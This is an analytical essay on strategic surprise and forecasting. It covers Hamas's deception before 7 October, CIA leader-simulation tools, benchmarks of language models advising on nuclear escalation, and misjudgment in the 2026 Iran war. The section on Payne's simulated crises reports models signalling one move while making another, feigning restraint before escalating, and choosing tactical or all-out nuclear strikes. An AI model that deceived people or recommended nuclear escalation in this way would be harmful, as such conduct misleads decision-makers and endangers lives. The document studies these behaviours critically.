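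The military's inquiry says that Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics that reinforced this perception". According to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, the inquiry also treats Hamas's efforts to reach understandings with Israel as part of the deception. The inquiry may overstate the deception, because an army that has been surprised has a motive to credit the enemy with cunning, and not all the quiet was staged. Zitun reports that the Covid pandemic delayed the plan by two years because Hamas needed its resources elsewhere. A government that needs calm to build up its forces also behaves much like one that is pretending to want peace. But Hamas documents captured during the war support the inquiry's main finding. One of them, written less than a month before the attack and described in i24NEWS's *October 7*, recommends opening with an unexpected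 strike that would break the usual pattern.

Senior Hamas leaders said openly and repeatedly that they intended to attack Israel. One of them, Saleh al-Arouri, warned of a large regional war in an interview on 25 August 2023. Israeli analysts discounted these threats because any movement of this kind would make them. They relied instead on Hamas's restraint, because they thought it would hold back only if it was deterred.

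### How an index becomes a signal

The steps by which restraint misled Israel in 2023 could mislead any estimator, human or machine.

1. **The estimator relies on an index.** Israeli intelligence judged Hamas largely by whether it joined in when Israel struck Islamic Jihad, and by whether it wanted money and permits.
2. **The adversary learns which one.** Israeli generals described their reasoning in public. Israel also rewarded calm with economic benefits, so Hamas could work out what it was looking for without reading a word of intelligence.
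3. **The index becomes a signal.** Once Hamas knew that quiet would reassure Israel, it could keep quiet on purpose, whatever it intended.
4. **Each quiet month adds false confidence.** The estimator goes on treating new restraint as fresh evidence of peaceful intent.
5. **The estimator lowers its guard.** The military trusted its high-tech border fence and its early warning, and cut the number of troops on the border, which made an attack more attractive.

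An example with invented numbers shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that Hamas is planning a major attack, and assumes that Hamas would keep quiet in 95% of months without such a plan and in 80% of months with one. Each quiet month then multiplies the odds of a plan by 80/95, and after two years of quiet the chance has fallen below 0.5%. But a movement preparing a surprise attack has good reason to keep quiet too. If it would also do so in 95% of months, two years of quiet are no evidence either way and the chance is still 20%. If it is more careful than a movement with no attack planned, and keeps quiet in 99% of months, the chance rises to about 40%.

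This analyst, unlike the leader who counted one fact four times, could count every month correctly and still be wrong, because the adversary controls the 80%. More data of the same kind would make him more confident but no more accurate. A statistical model that estimated the figure from past behaviour would make the same error unless its designers considered how an adversary who knew about it would act.

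### The plan and the warnings

Israel had evidence about Hamas that did not depend on the group's apparent restraint. Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan to overrun the IDF's Gaza Division and seize Israeli towns. It received one version of the plan, which the Israelis called Jericho Wall, in 2018 and a newer one in 2022. The Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, did not consider the plan a realistic threat, according to Michigan Public (2025). Military Intelligence also dismissed it, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The military never made it a scenario to prepare for.

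Some junior staff took the threat more seriously. Lawfare describes a non-commissioned officer who wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets. Women soldiers who watched the fence through cameras also reported suspicious activity. About two months before the attack, an officer in the Gaza Division's intelligence branch noticed that Hamas's training resembled the Jericho Wall attack plan. Bar-Joseph writes that the division's chief intelligence officer called a broad attack "pompous" and "not serious", and did not mention the possibility when the chief of staff toured the division a month later.

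On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence received at least five warning signs, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Dozens of Israeli SIM cards were activated in phones in Gaza. The Shin Bet had arranged for Hamas to get such cards so that their activation would warn of a ground attack, and Hayman later called them a "red button". Yet neither the chief of staff nor the regional commanders issued an alert order. An officer in the Southern Command consulted an indicators and warnings model, which Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes as a set of anomalies that suggest the enemy's intentions when they appear together. The new head of Military Intelligence has since accepted recommendations to revise the military's warning models.

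Nobody has published how many similar alarms in earlier years were not followed by an attack, so it is hard to say how strong these warnings should have looked. The Jericho Wall plan is less open to this objection because it showed what an attack would look like and Hamas was rehearsing it, though it did not prove that Hamas had decided to attack.

Israel's political leaders also made errors. Bar-Joseph argues that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted Hamas to stay in power in Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority in the West Bank, so his policy depended on Hamas being deterred. *Bringing Politics Back In*, a 2024 study of the surprise, similarly holds that leaders' priorities explain which warnings they challenge or ignore. In 2023 Military Intelligence warned Netanyahu in four letters that Israel's internal conflict over his judicial reforms was weakening its deterrence,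 and he thought such warnings exaggerated. But those letters could not have alerted him to the danger from Gaza, because the same analysts thought that Hamas in particular was still deterred, and the head of research expected any attack to come from the north.

The evidence on the politicians is thin, since the military's inquiries covered the military. Three years after the attack Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, as Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

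### What the machines did

Before 2023, Israeli Military Intelligence relied heavily on signals intelligence, especially on what the press calls the "secret tool", a group of costly projects that gave it access to Hamas's closest secrets. The military's inquiry found that this reliance had for years reduced the weight given to other sources. Many officers also assumed that the tool would warn them if Hamas ever prepared an attack, much as Zeira had counted on his listening devices.

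Israel's other sources had weakened. The military's agent-running unit had stopped recruiting in Gaza more than a decade earlier, and the Shin Bet's network there suffered serious damage in 2018. Military Intelligence broke up its open-source unit in 2021. Its signals unit, Unit 8200, stopped listening to the walkie-talkies that Hamas used in training, although Israeli civilians who tuned in heard a lot. On the morning of the attack, only three of the six observation balloons along the border were working. Israel National News reports that one of Unit 8200's systems also failed overnight and came back only at 5 a.m., an hour and a half before the assault.

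None of this required AI. In its published findings, the military blames mistaken beliefs, narrow collection and a lack of debate. The closest an investigator has come to blaming AI is a remark by Roni Numa, the retired general who led a later investigation into Jericho Wall. He said in July 2026 that "very serious people" in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners who knew the culture (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). He did not say that the software had garbled or missed a particular warning.

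Ynetnews cites three sources who say that reliance on AI and similar technology shifted the military's priorities away from traditional practices. Some commentators worry that it weakened Unit 8200's custom of letting junior analysts bypass their commanders to warn more senior officers. This is possible, but it doesn't fit the known cases well, since some of the analysts' warnings did reach more senior officers, who rejected them.

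Whether better software would have helped depends on why Israeli intelligence failed, which is disputed. Yossi Kuperwasser's *The Perfect Storm*, another Hebrew-language study, argues that Israel had the information and misjudged its meaning. Bar-Joseph thinks that 1973 was almost entirely a failure of that kind, but that in 2023 Israel also lacked concrete information about Hamas's decision to attack. If Bar-Joseph is right, a program analysing the same intercepts would have lacked that information too. A language model could have transcribed hours of walkie-talkie traffic and flagged al-Arouri's interview, which would have made up for some of the staff Israel had cut. It could also have compared Hamas's exercises with Jericho Wall, but people had already noticed the resemblance and failed to persuade their superiors. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2025)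 expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, partly because the necessary data are often missing.

### The devil's advocate

After the 1973 war, Israeli Military Intelligence set up a department to argue against other departments' assessments. Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas* dates it to 1974 and gives its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true". The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the department's head warned four times in the three weeks before the 2023 attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. Two of those warnings went to all senior military and political decision-makers, but the prevailing assessment did not change.

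Israel had more real disagreement in 1973, when the department did not exist. Several branch heads in Military Intelligence, the commander of the signals unit and one of Bandman's own section heads thought war was coming. Zeira kept their doubts from the cabinet and presented a single view. In 2023, Bar-Joseph says in Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026), most of the directorate was wrong along with its chief, which he calls "intolerable conformity". The military's inquiry found no meaningful attempt over the years to question the military's beliefs about Gaza. It called for a mechanism to do so, although the military had had one for nearly half a century.

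A devil's advocate's warning carries little information because objecting is his job. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance of attack. If the devil's advocate would object in 80% of the months before an attack and in 60% of ordinary months, his objection raises the reader's estimate only to about 7%. If an ordinary analyst breaks with colleagues in 20% of the months before an attack but in only 2% of ordinary months, his objection raises it to about a third. An objection from a language model told to argue the opposite case would be even easier to discount, because the model would object every time.

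Anyone's dissent can still be worth reading if it includes something others can check. In September 2023, a dissenter could have pointed out the resemblance between Hamas's exercises and Jericho Wall, or asked how an enemy planning a surprise would have behaved since 2021.

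## Language models in the role of foreign leaders

An analyst who asks how an enemy planning a surprise would have behaved has to reason from the enemy's position. Israeli analysts had to do this in their heads, and in 1964 American officials did it by playing Hanoi's leaders in a Pentagon war game. A computer can do part of this work by simulating the decision-makers. The CIA used such a program in the 1980s, and by January 2025 its analysts could talk to chatbots that imitated foreign presidents and prime ministers.

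### Policon

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita designed the earlier program, which the CIA called Policon after the company that supplied it. Analysts used it to forecast, for example, Egypt's policy towards Israel and Pakistan's stand on the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan.

They first expressed the possible outcomes as points on a line. Then they listed everyone who could influence the decision and gave each actor three numbers: a position x on the line, an amount of influence c, and a salience s between 0 and 1, which is how much the actor cares about this issue compared with everything else it has to deal with. The first forecast is

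(sum of c × s × x) / (sum of c × s)

so each actor pulls the outcome towards its own position with a force of c × s.

Suppose a government must decide how far to go to keep a disputed island, on a scale from 0 (giving it up) to 100 (full war).

| Actor | x | c | s | c × s | c × s × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 200 |
| Army chief | 90 | 6 | 1.0 | 6 | 540 |
| Finance minister | 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
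| Total | | | | 12 | 750 |

The forecast is 750/12, or 62.5. The president has the most influence, but the army chief focuses almost entirely on this issue, so the forecast is well above the president's position. The full program then simulated rounds of bargaining, in which actors challenged each other and the weaker ones shifted their positions.

If analysts wrongly put the army chief at 60, the first forecast drops to 47.5. His true position is private, and no formula can recover it. Salience causes a different problem, because the other side's actions can change it. Before April 1982 the British cabinet had hardly discussed the Falklands. Suppose an analyst in Buenos Aires had put Margaret Thatcher at 100, with an influence of 10 and a salience of 0.1, and officials who wanted to save money at 20, with an influence of 5 and a salience of 0.6. The forecast would have been 40. After Argentine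 troops landed, Thatcher's salience would have risen to about 1 and the forecast to 82, although nobody in London had changed position.

Stanley Feder, who worked with the model at the CIA, reported that its forecasts and those of traditional analysis were both right about 90% of the time, but that the model's were more precise, hitting the bull's eye about twice as often. Precision matters because a vague forecast is easier to get right. The 90% figure is little evidence of skill, however, unless we know how hard the questions were. Someone who forecast every year up to 1982 that Argentina would not invade the Falklands would have been right more than 90% of the time. Feder was also judging a method he had helped to use, and outsiders cannot rescore most of the forecasts.

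*The European Union Decides* (2006) independently tested the general approach by comparing rival bargaining models on 162 disputed points of European legislation. Simple averages of the governments' positions did at least as well as the elaborate models. Much of Policon's success may therefore have come from asking experts for each actor's position separately and then averaging. Averages suit legislation, where governments can settle on a middle position, better than a crisis, where a government must choose whether to go to war.

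Policon did have one clear strength. Anyone who disagreed with the forecast could look at the table and say which number was wrong.

### The CIA's chatbots

The CIA spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign leaders, according to a New York Times article republished in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Teams at the agency have long written profiles of such leaders from secret and public information to predict what they will do, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised it as an example of fast and cheap development. The article doesn't say which leaders the CIA imitates or how accurate the imitations are.

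Having a language model play a foreign leader has some merit. As Schelling saw, an outsider often has to predict a decision that a government hasn't made yet, and role-play is one way to do it. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts. About 60% of the time, groups that acted out the parties reached the real decision, while people who only thought about the conflict picked it about a third of the time. The Pentagon's war games of 1964 also anticipated Hanoi's behaviour better than the statistics did. A language model can repeat such an exercise hundreds of times in an afternoon.

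But Green's role-players were people, and a language model may not be a good substitute for them. Researchers outside the agencies have mostly studied this question with published models and invented crises.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In one of the most detailed studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

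Payne based the two leaders loosely on those of the Cold War around 1958 to 1962. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak after early failures abroad. Premier Beta is a veteran party leader of humble origins who likes dramatic gestures. Alpha has more nuclear weapons, and Beta has a larger army. Each model went through three phases on every turn.

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation and rated its opponent's credibility in two ways: whether its recent signals had matched its actions, and whether it followed through on its stated objectives. Payne calls the second rating "resolve".
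2. **Forecast.** The model predicted the opponent's next move, with a level of confidence and a reason.
3. **Decision.** The model announced one move and chose another, which could be the same or different. Both sides moved at once, so neither saw the other's choice beforehand.

The models chose their moves from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a value that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A return to the start line was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, and a first tactical nuclear strike was 450. At the nuclear levels, a random accident sometimes raised a move by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

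| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents rated its recent signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its resolve highly credible | 46% | 51% | 26% |
| Average error of its forecasts, in ladder points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Opponent's move minus its forecast, on average | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
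| Games in which it chose 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games won against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5.2 got the best rating for resolve but lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. Payne's explanation is that opponents trusted it to do what it said, and it said it would hold back and did. A high score therefore meant that a model acted consistently with its stated aims, not that it would fight if pushed. An analyst who saw only "resolve: highly credible" in a briefing could have wrongly expected GPT-5.2 to fight.

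The summary figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it comes within 50 points of the actual move, and Claude's forecasts met that standard 66% of the time. But comprehensive sanctions have a value of 30 and a full-scale conventional assault a value of 80, so a forecast of sanctions would count as exact even if the adversary launched an assault. An average error of 85 points covers almost the whole distance from peace to all-out conventional war, though it is smaller than most of the steps between nuclear options.

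GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. The two models could therefore have given a leader opposite advice based on the same reports about the same opponent.

### When restraint misled the opponent

GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. Its average move rose from 78 points to 200, and it won six of its eight deadline games against the other models. Payne suspects that its training, in which human raters reward some answers over others, taught it to avoid escalation unless defeat was otherwise certain, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Its opponents kept predicting that it would be as restrained as before.

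In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude's assessment was that "their resolve may be cracking", though desperation might change this. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities, a much higher step on the escalation ladder, and won the game.

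Gemini made a similar forecast in a 20-turn game in which each side faced the overthrow of its government. GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and on turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini's assessment described a steady gap between GPT-5.2's words and deeds, and it forecast all-out conventional war for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. In another deadline game, Gemini's output raised the possibility that repeated false alarms were hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat.

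Both models' instructions included the deadline. A player that expects another turn can hold back and act later, which is impossible on the last turn. Play in the early turns was therefore weak evidence about the final one, much as restraint in a minor incident is weak evidence of how a state will act when a vital interest is at stake. The models' text contained the warning, but the forecast did not reflect it, as had happened at the CIA in June 1950.

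The models also erred in the other direction. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and the opponents assessed accidents as deliberate aggression.

### How much nuclear use the games really show

Payne writes that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. That figure is somewhat too high because he counts every move at 450 or above, and two of the options above 450 are threats to launch an all-out strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had picked lower but already extreme options. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

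The rules help to explain this. Whichever side chose the higher step on the ladder gained territory, and territory decided the winner. A concession lost ground and earned nothing, since the game had no reward for peace, trade or survival as such. Some of the instructions also pushed hard towards escalation. In one scenario, both sides were told that whichever hesitated faced "total annihilation". A model that escalated was following these incentives, so we can't infer from the games how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons, or how often the same models would recommend it in an ordinary briefing. The games also had no human players for comparison.

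The differences between the models are harder to dismiss, because all three played under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played both leaders in the same scenario for 40 turns, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The two games gave President Alpha and Premier Beta the same biographies but used different models to play them.

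### Changing the country

CSIS, the institute that ran the 2023 crisis games with human players, has instead tested the effect of changing which country a model advises. Its *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* summarises a 2025 benchmark that put 400 scenarios to several models and collected more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some widely used models were much more likely to recommend escalation than others, and GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT from 2024, was among the more restrained. All of them were more likely to advise the United States, Britain and France to escalate than to advise Russia or China to do so. CSIS attributed this to the training data.

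The companies have since replaced those models, and a second benchmark from the same team produced different results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 scenarios about escalation and 75 on other nuclear questions, and put them to eight newer models five times each. The scenarios described an unnamed state, and the team filled in the name of one nuclear power after another, changing nothing else. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. France's rate was now close to Russia's, and China's was slightly below Britain's. The first benchmark covered escalation of every kind, not just nuclear, so the change may not be a true reversal. But an analyst who had learned in 2025 to correct for models that made Western states too aggressive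 would have had little use for that correction a year later.

The advice also depended on the model. Baidu's ERNIE recommended nuclear options in 8% of its answers and the Chinese model GLM in 23%. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use in under 2% of its answers.

The same model often answered the same prompt differently. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An analyst who asks a simulated leader a question once therefore sees only one of several possible answers. If a model answers "fight" 60% of the time, a hundred runs will usually give a figure between 50% and 70%, and ten thousand will give almost exactly 60%. The extra runs give a more precise estimate of how the model will answer, but not of how likely the real leader is to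 fight.

The language of a prompt can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same choice about a nuclear launch and changed only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A model asked in English to play Kim Jong Un might therefore choose differently if asked in Korean.

The way an analyst describes a crisis can change how aggressively simulated leaders act. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in the dispute over Greenland. In the English-language games, the share of aggressive moves rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, and it rose for all eight models. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's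 right to decide its own future, the share was 10.9%. About 12% of these English games seem to have come from a program that stood in for the models during testing, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the direction of the effect is still a warning. An analyst who already believes that a crisis is about coercion will probably describe it that way and get tougher answers from the simulated leaders, which would seem to confirm the analyst's belief.

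### The leader, the record or the model

A simulated leader's answer could reflect the real leader, what has been published about that leader, or the model's general tendencies. Each possibility suggests a way to test for it.

Giving different models the same leader's role shows how their habits differ. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) told several models that they led a nuclear-armed country and asked how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to order an invasion. He varied seven facts about the situation and ran every combination 100 times. High domestic support raised the main model's score by about 26 points and a good chance of victory raised it by about 23, while heavy casualties, economic damage and foreign condemnation lowered it by smaller amounts. Most of the other models responded to the same factors, but their average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet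 3.5. An adviser who misread these scores as chances of war would have put GPT-4o's well below the 20% threshold in the first section's example and Claude's well above it.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used GPT-4o to simulate participants in three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and others had run with people. One tested whether people take more risks to avoid losses, another whether they see a costly military incident as deliberate, and the third whether they dislike a proposal more when it comes from an adversary. The simulations matched the direction of the human result in all three experiments with individuals and in five of six comparisons with groups. Here too, they were less reliable on the size of the effects. The published results may have been in GPT-4o's training data, and the human participants were not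 national leaders. Still, the findings are evidence that simulation can help. For example, a model that reproduces people's tendency to see hostile intent in accidents might help a government anticipate how an adversary will interpret an accident it causes.

The two studies suggest that a simulated leader is more useful for identifying what would make an adversary more or less willing to fight than for estimating how likely it is to fight. But a leader choosing between escalating and holding back needs to know how likely the adversary is to fight.

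An analyst can see the effect of the record by keeping the same model and changing the leader, as Jensen and colleagues did with countries. Their models evidently drew on specific information about the countries. In a small set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That may reflect good knowledge of Chinese policy, but the promise is a signal, and a simulation that repeats it adds nothing to what Beijing already says.

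Chatbots that imitate leaders using their public statements generally have this weakness. In the winter of 2021–22 Russian officials repeatedly denied that they planned to invade Ukraine, and a chatbot trained on their statements could easily have denied it too, shortly before the invasion. Hamas's leaders kept promising to attack Israel and eventually did, but a chatbot trained on their statements would have given the same answer in every quiet year, so it would not have shown when the attack was coming. The CIA can add secret documents that outsiders don't have, but these would help only if they recorded a decision, and Britain's secret documents from March 1982 did not.

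If a language model playing a foreign leader answers that he would fight, that should change an analyst's estimate only slightly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the real leader would fight. The model answers "yes" in 80% of cases where the real leader would fight, but also in 60% of cases where he wouldn't, because leaders who are bluffing also make threats. A "yes" then raises the estimate only to 25%.

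Testing whether a simulation captures a particular leader requires comparing it with what that leader did. This is easy for members of the European Parliament, who each cast hundreds of votes. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) compared simulated members with their recorded votes. Extra information about a member helped to steer the model, but the models leaned to the centre-left even when playing politicians who did not. Most leaders face only one or two serious crises in a career, which leaves little to compare a simulation with. Historical crises make poor tests because the model's training data already includes what the leader decided, such as Truman's decision to send troops to Korea in June 1950.

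There is also some evidence that models don't distinguish well between people. Payne cites an earlier US–China war game in which models were more aggressive than national security experts and did not respond meaningfully to differences in the opponents' characters. Newer models may do better. But if a model plays a cautious premier and a reckless one in much the same way, its answers only describe premiers in general. The problem is worse when one model plays every side, as in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which prompts a single model to make decisions for five governments. If all five back down, their decisions are not independent evidence of how governments behave, because the same model made them all.

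The CIA could run a better test than anyone outside it. Its analysts could record a chatbot's answers before a summit, an ultimatum or a military exercise, put the same questions to several models and to colleagues who have read the same files, and score all the answers afterwards. Since these would mostly be small decisions, a good score would not prove that the chatbot could predict a war, but a bad score would be a strong reason not to ask it about larger decisions.

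## The 2026 Iran war: who misjudged Tehran and what AI did

Payne's simulated leaders misjudged one another in invented crises. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and President Trump acted on a badly wrong estimate of how its government would respond. Nine months later that government was still in power and still claiming attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf. The US military had a language model in its planning software by the time of the attack, and some commentators blamed AI for the mistake. The published evidence suggests that people were mainly responsible, but nobody has published what the software contributed to the estimate, if anything.

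### Iran's measured replies

Iran had clashed with Israel or the United States three times in the two years before the war, and each time it did less than it could have. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes Iran's missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024 as carefully choreographed, with measured waves that often lacked precision. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Fordow and other Iranian nuclear sites. In response, Iran gave notice and then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within a day.

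Some observers took this for hesitation or weakness. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, calls it a strategy of saving the stronger options while studying how American and Israeli missile defences reacted. Iran did have stronger options, as it showed in 2026. It is harder to check whether Iran held back to study missile defences, because a government that held back out of fear would also have learned something about interceptors, and would later have good reason to describe its caution as a plan.

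An analyst could have seen the limits of this evidence without knowing Iran's motive. In all three clashes, Iran's leaders could reasonably expect to stay in power if they held back. In February 2026, the attackers killed the supreme leader on the first day and invited Iranians to overthrow the rest of the leadership, so holding back offered those who remained little.

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that Iran would fight hard. If each act of restraint multiplies those odds by two thirds, as before, three clashes in which Iran holds back lower the chance to 23%. But the analyst needed to know whether Iran would fight hard for its government's survival, and almost any government would show restraint in smaller clashes. If a resolved government would hold back in 95% of them and an unresolved one in 98%, the same three clashes lower the chance only to 48%.

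Two other events encouraged optimism. In January American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a single raid. *Missing Intelligence*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that this inflated Trump's expectations of Iran. He was still making the comparison on 3 December, when he posted, "We won the war in Venezuela in one day" (CBS News, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). The other event was the recent nationwide protests in Iran, which the security forces brutally suppressed. The protests showed that many Iranians wanted the government gone, but the suppression showed how far the government would go to stay in power, which was better evidence of its resolve.

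### The theory of quick success

In early February, Benjamin Netanyahu brought Trump an optimistic estimate that force could quickly shatter Iran's military, that the regime would then be too weak to keep retaliating, and that pressure might even bring it down. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* summarises this estimate from news accounts of the White House debate. According to Just Security's *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?*, the Mossad had reportedly promised Netanyahu that covert action could set off a quick uprising, and he passed this on to Trump.

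The only part of this theory that concerned resolve was the expectation that Iran would soon stop retaliating or accept American terms. The predicted uprising made resolve seem irrelevant, because a leader who counts on a government collapsing has little reason to ask how much it would endure if it survived.

It is uncertain how firmly Trump himself believed the regime would collapse. In his address on the first day, he promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and to give Iranians a chance to topple their rulers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that regime change was the aim.

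The deployments before the war are some evidence of what the administration expected. RUSI reasons that a government expecting heavy attacks on the Gulf states would first have put a wider variety of defences there, and that one expecting trouble in Hormuz would have prioritised destroying the Revolutionary Guards' small attack boats over Iran's conventional navy. This resembles an index in Jervis's sense, because nobody leaves bases exposed to mislead observers. But the gaps in defences were also partly due to shortage. An official told Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Ahead of strikes, Trump was told Iran attack is high risk*, that the United States had rushed air defences to the region but had a limited supply.

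### The war Iran fought

The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and an estimated 40 officials. Iran fired back at Israel and nearby Gulf Arab states the same day. It went on to attack more than a dozen countries in the Middle East and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which caused an energy crisis. On 8 March Iran's leading clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him.

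Iran now seemed to be trying to increase the political and economic pressure on its opponents over a long period. Chatham House describes its targeting as more selective than in earlier rounds, with attacks on Gulf energy plants, ports and logistics centres that did disproportionate damage for the number of missiles used. A state with that plan can succeed without winning battles if it outlasts its opponents' patience, as Hanoi did.

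The heaviest fighting stopped with a ceasefire in April. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding that allowed 60 days for negotiation, but it lasted only about three weeks. Iran attacked ships that were using a route near the coast of Oman instead of its preferred route through Iranian waters, and the United States responded by hitting more than 170 military targets (The Week, *Strait of Hormuz standoff*, 2026). Trump declared the ceasefire over but said that talks would continue (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026).

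By July Iran was making much the same demands as before the war and had added control of Hormuz. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that on 23 November talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes at a lower level than in the spring, and the United States was blockading Iran's ports while Iran claimed control of the strait. The next day Iran ordered Hormuz shut "further", and Qatar's prime minister was pressing Washington to restart talks, according to Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026).

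Iran could still give way. Its currency was at record lows in July, and by 3 December the American blockade had turned back or redirected 163 commercial vessels. Trump says the blockade is succeeding without major force. But the administration had spoken of reaching its objectives in perhaps weeks, and that did not happen.

### What the analysts had written

The National Intelligence Council, which writes the American agencies' joint assessments, had judged in a classified February report that neither limited air strikes nor a longer, larger campaign was likely to put a new government in power, even if the attack killed Iran's leadership. It saw no unified opposition ready to take over, and expected the establishment to preserve continuity if Khamenei died. Two people who knew the report described it to the Associated Press (Price and Jalonick, 2026, *U.S. intel assessment*).

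The two anonymous officials spoke on 9 March, after Iran's government had survived its leader's death, and officials have a motive to recall good advice once a war is going badly. But the document predates the war, and the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* had also reported its contents.

According to press accounts, the president's advisers were blunter. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, reportedly called the regime-change scenario "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it with an expletive. Vice President JD Vance was sceptical about escalation. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out the operational risks but made no recommendation. The CIA had also judged that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards might replace Khamenei, though it presented no outcome as certain.

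Trump also heard a more encouraging account. An official told Stewart and Ali that Trump's briefers described the operation as high-risk and high-reward, warning of major American casualties but also speaking of a generational shift in the Middle East in America's favour. A second official said the White House had heard that Iranian missiles might overwhelm the defences of several American bases.

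A president could have believed all of this and still attacked. In the earlier formula, let success (a generational shift) be worth 10 and failure −4. Attacking then has a positive expected value if the chance of success is above 4/14, or about 29%. American agencies' standards use "unlikely" for chances between 20% and 45%. At 20% the expected value is 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, and at 45% it is 4.5 − 2.2 = 2.3. If the council wrote only that success was unlikely, its wording fit both a negative and a positive expected value, as the CIA's "not probable" had in October 1950.

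This reading is generous to Trump. If he had knowingly taken a long shot, Iran's response should not have surprised him, but he said that the attacks on the Gulf states and the scale of the reaction did. He might have said so to excuse the result. But Hegseth was also reportedly "caught off guard", and this and the thin defences in the Gulf suggest that Trump misjudged how Iran would respond and was not just willing to take a large risk.

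### Warning set aside, or intelligence that failed

Just Security, an American law and policy journal, makes the fullest argument that the analysts did their job. Its article calls the failure "permission capture", meaning that the president receives the warning intact but discounts it because he values the voices that permit action over those that complicate it. The article finds this pattern at three stages. Before the war, the warning competed with Netanyahu's theory of quick success. During the war, leaked assessments of Iran's remaining strength competed with daily briefings about progress. In the negotiations before the June memorandum, doubts about Tehran's intentions competed with Trump's need for a way out.

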